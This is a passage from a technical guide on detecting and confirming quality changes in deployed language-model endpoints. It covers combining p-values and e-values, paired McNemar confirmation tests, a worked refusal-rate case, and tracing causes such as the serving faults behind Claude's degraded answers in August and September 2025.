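X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K)

If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. Three p-values of 0.10 give an X of 13.8 and a combined p-value of 0.032, because three independent results that low would be unusual.

If the three tests are copies, however, they provide no more evidence than one test, and the correct p-value is still 0.10. Fisher's method would then reject "no change" at the nominal 5% level whenever the shared p-value was below 0.123, so its real false-alarm rate would be 12.3%. With ten copies, it would be about 21%. Detectors run on the same series are similar enough to cause this problem, even though they are not exact copies.

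In the Amazon ICLR paper *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use Fisher's method to combine p-values from separate benchmarks, treating the benchmarks' questions as independent samples. They also calculate two other overall p-values from the same answers. One pools all the questions, which works best when a decline affects every benchmark, and the other uses the benchmark with the most significant drop. Because the three p-values depend on one another, they don't combine them with Fisher's method. Instead, they flag a model if any of the three is below 5%, which by Bonferroni's argument limits the false positive rate to 15%. In their simulations the rate was usually lower.

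E-values are easier to combine. Each has an expected value of at most 1 if nothing has changed, so their average does too, even when the e-values depend on each other. The average therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 if nothing has changed. Suppose three detectors give e-values of 30, 4 and 1. The first passes 20 alone, but the average is 11.7, which is too low for an alarm at the 5% level. Using only the largest e-value, chosen after seeing all three, would require a threshold of 60.

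Multiplying the e-values would give 120, but the product is valid only if they are independent or if each remains fair given the earlier ones. Two detectors run on the same readings satisfy neither condition. The analyst can average the e-values with unequal weights, such as half for the detector most likely to catch the expected change, but has to choose the weights before seeing the data.

The analyst can also average the totals of detectors that restart their bets, but should then set the threshold from the required run length.

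### What each alarm should trigger

An analyst can use each detector for what it does well instead of combining them into one vote. After a point alarm, the analyst should repeat the probes immediately, because the fault may be gone in an hour, and save the original replies, error codes and response times. If the repeat is normal, the original reading should still stay in the series, because replacing only the extreme readings would make the series look steadier than it is.

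An alarm from the cumulative sum starts an investigation. The shift has usually lasted for days by then, so there is time to check the probes, judge and software before spending money on confirmation.

Segmentation dates the change. If the analyst runs it only after another detector's alarm, it can't trigger an investigation by itself, so it uses none of the false-alarm budget. The analyst should run it again a week or two later, when there are more readings from the new level.

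The confirmation test uses new answers. If these don't share the old answers' errors, the rate of false confirmations is the first stage's false-alarm rate multiplied by the test's false-positive rate. For example, if the first stage gives one false alarm a month and the test has a false-positive rate of 1%, chance alone produces a false confirmation once every 100 months on average.

Confirming each alarm with a second run allows the first thresholds to be lower. If the limits and the sum together are allowed one false alarm every 30 days, the limits can drop to about 2.4 sigma and the sum's threshold to about 3. A one-sigma shift then takes about 6 days to detect, compared with 11 days when the thresholds are set for one false alarm every 370 days. Each series will also need about one unnecessary confirmation run a month.

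### Four conditions for a significant departure

An alarm is a reason to look more closely, and the analyst needs a stricter standard before reporting that a model has changed. A departure from the baseline is significant if it meets four conditions:

1. It is unlikely under null runs, and not only according to a formula.
2. It exceeds the tolerance, which the analyst fixed in advance.
3. It persists for a period that the analyst also fixed in advance, using readings taken after the alarm.
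4. It recurs on fresh data, preferably in answers to probes that the monitor hasn't used before.

For the first condition, the number of null runs limits how small the estimated p-value can be. If none of 60 null runs produces a score as extreme as the new one, the usual estimate is 1/61, or 1.6%. Estimating smaller p-values requires replayed series or many more null runs.

Tolerances need the same care as alarm thresholds. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that developers write a contract for each type of risk and review any model update that violates it. Their example requires a pass rate above 95% for database code, perfect formatting of structured output and no security violations. But an unchanged model that makes a formatting error in one answer in 1,000 will fail a perfect-score requirement on 200 probes 18% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge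 choosing the thresholds in their experiments by intuition.

The third condition excludes faults that ended before the analyst could confirm them. These faults may still have harmed users, so the analyst should record them as brief events rather than lasting departures, and include the saved replies as evidence. If a four-day fault matters for a product, the analyst should shorten the required period and probe more often.

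### The paired confirmation test

Kübler and colleagues' main test, based on one McNemar published in 1947, suits the fourth condition. It compares two sets of answers to the same questions. Most questions pass both times or fail both times. These don't help show which set is better, so the test uses only the questions whose result changed. Let b be the number of questions that passed before and fail now, and c the number that failed before and pass now.

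If accuracy hasn't changed, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of one half. The one-sided p-value is the chance of getting the observed b or more.

In one experiment, researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an 8-bit key-value cache, the store of intermediate results that the model reuses as it writes. On 25,282 questions, accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points and 9.03% of the results flipped, which means about 1,240 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. The difference of 200 is 4.2 times the standard deviation expected from chance, and the exact p-value is 0.000017. If the analyst wrongly treated the two accuracy figures as independent, the drop would appear to be only 1.8 standard errors.

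Flips alone don't show that a model is worse. The researchers also tried four changes that should be harmless: a plain rerun, different serving software, one graphics processor instead of eight, and older hardware. These changes flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of results, about equally in both directions, and none of the tests detected a decline. An 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.7% of results without any measurable loss of accuracy.

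The paper claims that its tests can confidently detect drops as small as 0.3 points, but the evidence is weaker. Its example is Llama 3.3 70B with an 8-bit cache, where the three overall p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Multiplying the smallest by three gives 0.075, which is above 0.05.

The number of probes needed depends on how many results flip. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop δ at the 5% level, it is roughly

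N = 6.2 × flip rate / δ²

Detecting a one-point drop takes about 5,600 probes if 9% of them flip, but about 1,240 if 2% do, because extra flips that cancel out add noise without changing the size of the drop.

Removing questions that never flip in repeated runs saves money with little loss. Kübler and colleagues identified these questions by running the model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions, at a temperature of 0.3. The trimmed test set had 57% of the questions but kept 86% of the flips in one comparison and 89% in another. Some questions that the model always gets right are still worth keeping for drift monitoring, since a serious fault could make the model fail them.

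The test assumes that questions flip independently, so the analyst should avoid near-duplicate questions and spread the run over several days. It is also valid for only one planned analysis of the data. For repeated checks, the analyst can apply the betting test described earlier to the same kind of flips.

### One case from alarm to verdict

In this invented case, an analyst sends 400 borderline requests to a model every morning and records the percentage refused, which has a baseline of 20%. Two null runs differ on 8% of the probes, which implies a sigma of √(0.08/800), or 1.0 percentage point. The daily percentage in longer null runs also varies by about 1.0 point, so there is no sign of a shared daily error. The analyst sets a tolerance of 1 point and a budget of about one false alarm a year, which gives limits of 3.2 sigma and a cumulative sum with h = 5.45.

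After 90 ordinary days, the rates over the next six days are 21.25, 22, 21, 21.75, 21.25 and 22%. None is near the upper limit of 23.2%. With k = 0.5, the cumulative sum rises to 0.75, 2.25, 2.75, 4.0, 4.75 and 6.25, so it raises an alarm on day 96.

The analyst first checks whether the measurement itself has changed. The probe file and software versions have not changed. When the judge regrades 500 old replies, it changes 6 labels from answered to refused and 5 from refused to answered, so there is no sign that it has become stricter. A self-hosted model that receives the same probes through the same software still refuses at its usual rate.

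Segmentation puts the change between days 90 and 91. The last six readings average 1.54 sigma above the baseline, so the gain is 13.4, which exceeds the penalty of 9.1. For a shift of this size, dates within about two days of the estimate are also plausible.

To confirm the alarm, the analyst uses a reserve of 4,000 probes that the monitor has never used, with baseline responses collected over several days. If 8% of the probes switch between refusal and answer, a reserve of this size has about an 85% chance of detecting a 1.5-point rise in the refusal rate at the 1% level. The analyst sends the probes again over the following week. The model now refuses 196 requests that it answered before and answers 132 that it refused before. The refusal rate has risen from 20.0% to 21.6%, with a p-value of about 0.0003. An unpaired comparison would have given a p-value of about 0.04, which is not significant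 at the 1% level.

The estimated rise on the reserve is 1.6 points, but its one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.9, slightly below the tolerance. The ordinary probes keep running and average 21.7% in the 14 days after the alarm, a rise of 1.7 points. The standard error of this rise is 0.29, including the uncertainty in the baseline, so its lower limit is 1.2 points. The analyst leaves out the six readings that led to the alarm because including them would bias the estimate upwards.

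| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Unlikely under null runs | Replayed null runs give about one such alarm a year |
| Exceeds the tolerance of 1 point | Estimated rise of 1.7 points, lower limit 1.2 |
| Persists for 14 days | Average of 21.7% after the alarm |
| Recurs on fresh data | 196 flips to refusal and 132 to an answer, p = 0.0003 |

On day 110, the analyst can report that the endpoint's refusal rate on these borderline requests rose by an estimated 1.7 percentage points around day 91. A good report would also include the false-alarm budget and the number of null runs. If the lower limit had stayed at 0.9, the correct conclusion would have been that refusals had risen, but perhaps not by enough to matter.

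### Finding the cause

The four conditions show that the scores changed, but not why. The first checks in the case ruled out the most likely measurement faults. Each check has its own margin of error, so the control model's scores have to be steady enough for a shift of the size seen in the main series to be visible.

Next, the analyst can compare the date of the change with any identifiers returned with the answers, such as a model version, a build number or a field marking a safety filter refusal. Chishti and colleagues write that providers rarely expose version identifiers, which makes it hard to tell new weights from a new safety policy, a serving change or random variation. They recommend logging the model identifier and time of every test.

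Their trial shows how easily chance can be mistaken for a change. Working by hand with 25 prompts, each run three to five times, they found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next. They suggest a silent infrastructure change as the cause. But an unchanged model that makes this mistake one time in five would pass three runs in a row about half the time.

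Testing the same model on another endpoint can help identify the cause of a change. New weights should change behaviour wherever the provider has installed them, while a serving fault may affect only one endpoint. In an extreme example, Kübler and colleagues found that the accuracy of a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B fell by 39 points with vLLM, a program for serving models, but by much less in a spot check with other software. They concluded that vLLM probably had a bug.

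Anthropic's postmortem describes three overlapping faults behind Claude's poor answers in August and September 2025. The overlap made it difficult to attribute the poor answers to particular faults.

| Fault | When it affected the Claude API | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August, fix deployed on 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4, and until 28 August Opus 4 and 4.1 |
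| A compiler bug that could exclude the most likely token | From 25–26 August, rolled back on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

A single pass rate for Sonnet 4 would have combined the effects of all these faults. It might have fallen slightly on 5 August, again around 25 August, and further on 29 August, when a load-balancing change increased the misrouting. The first repair, on 2 September, would have come while the other faults were still present. Segmenting the series could have found several of these dates, but not which fault caused each step. A separate series for unexpected characters would have isolated the corrupted output, and Anthropic has since added tests for it.

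Comparing endpoints would have helped diagnose the misrouting. At its worst, the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude. In the earlier invented example, where the overall pass rate fell by up to 3.2 points, the Bedrock pass rate would have fallen by at most 0.04 points. The corrupted output didn't affect third-party platforms. An analyst who saw a decline only on Anthropic's own API would have had good reason to suspect the servers rather than the weights.

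The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up requests. A monitor that sent all its daily probes in one session might have found nearly every answer affected on one day and none the next. Sending each probe in a separate session would have given a steadier estimate of the share of bad answers.

The compiler bug could make a prompt fail on one request and work on the next, and Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. To confirm a fault like this, an analyst needs to compare failure rates over many requests, because a few successful repeats of the original prompt would prove little.

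For the overlapping Claude Code changes of spring 2026, the useful comparison would have been between the product and the API.

Public records of a fault can also appear late. Anthropic's status page for the 2025 faults, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September. The postmortem followed on 17 September, 43 days after the misrouting began. An analyst who finds no matching entry on the day of an alarm should record the cause as unknown and check again over the next few months.
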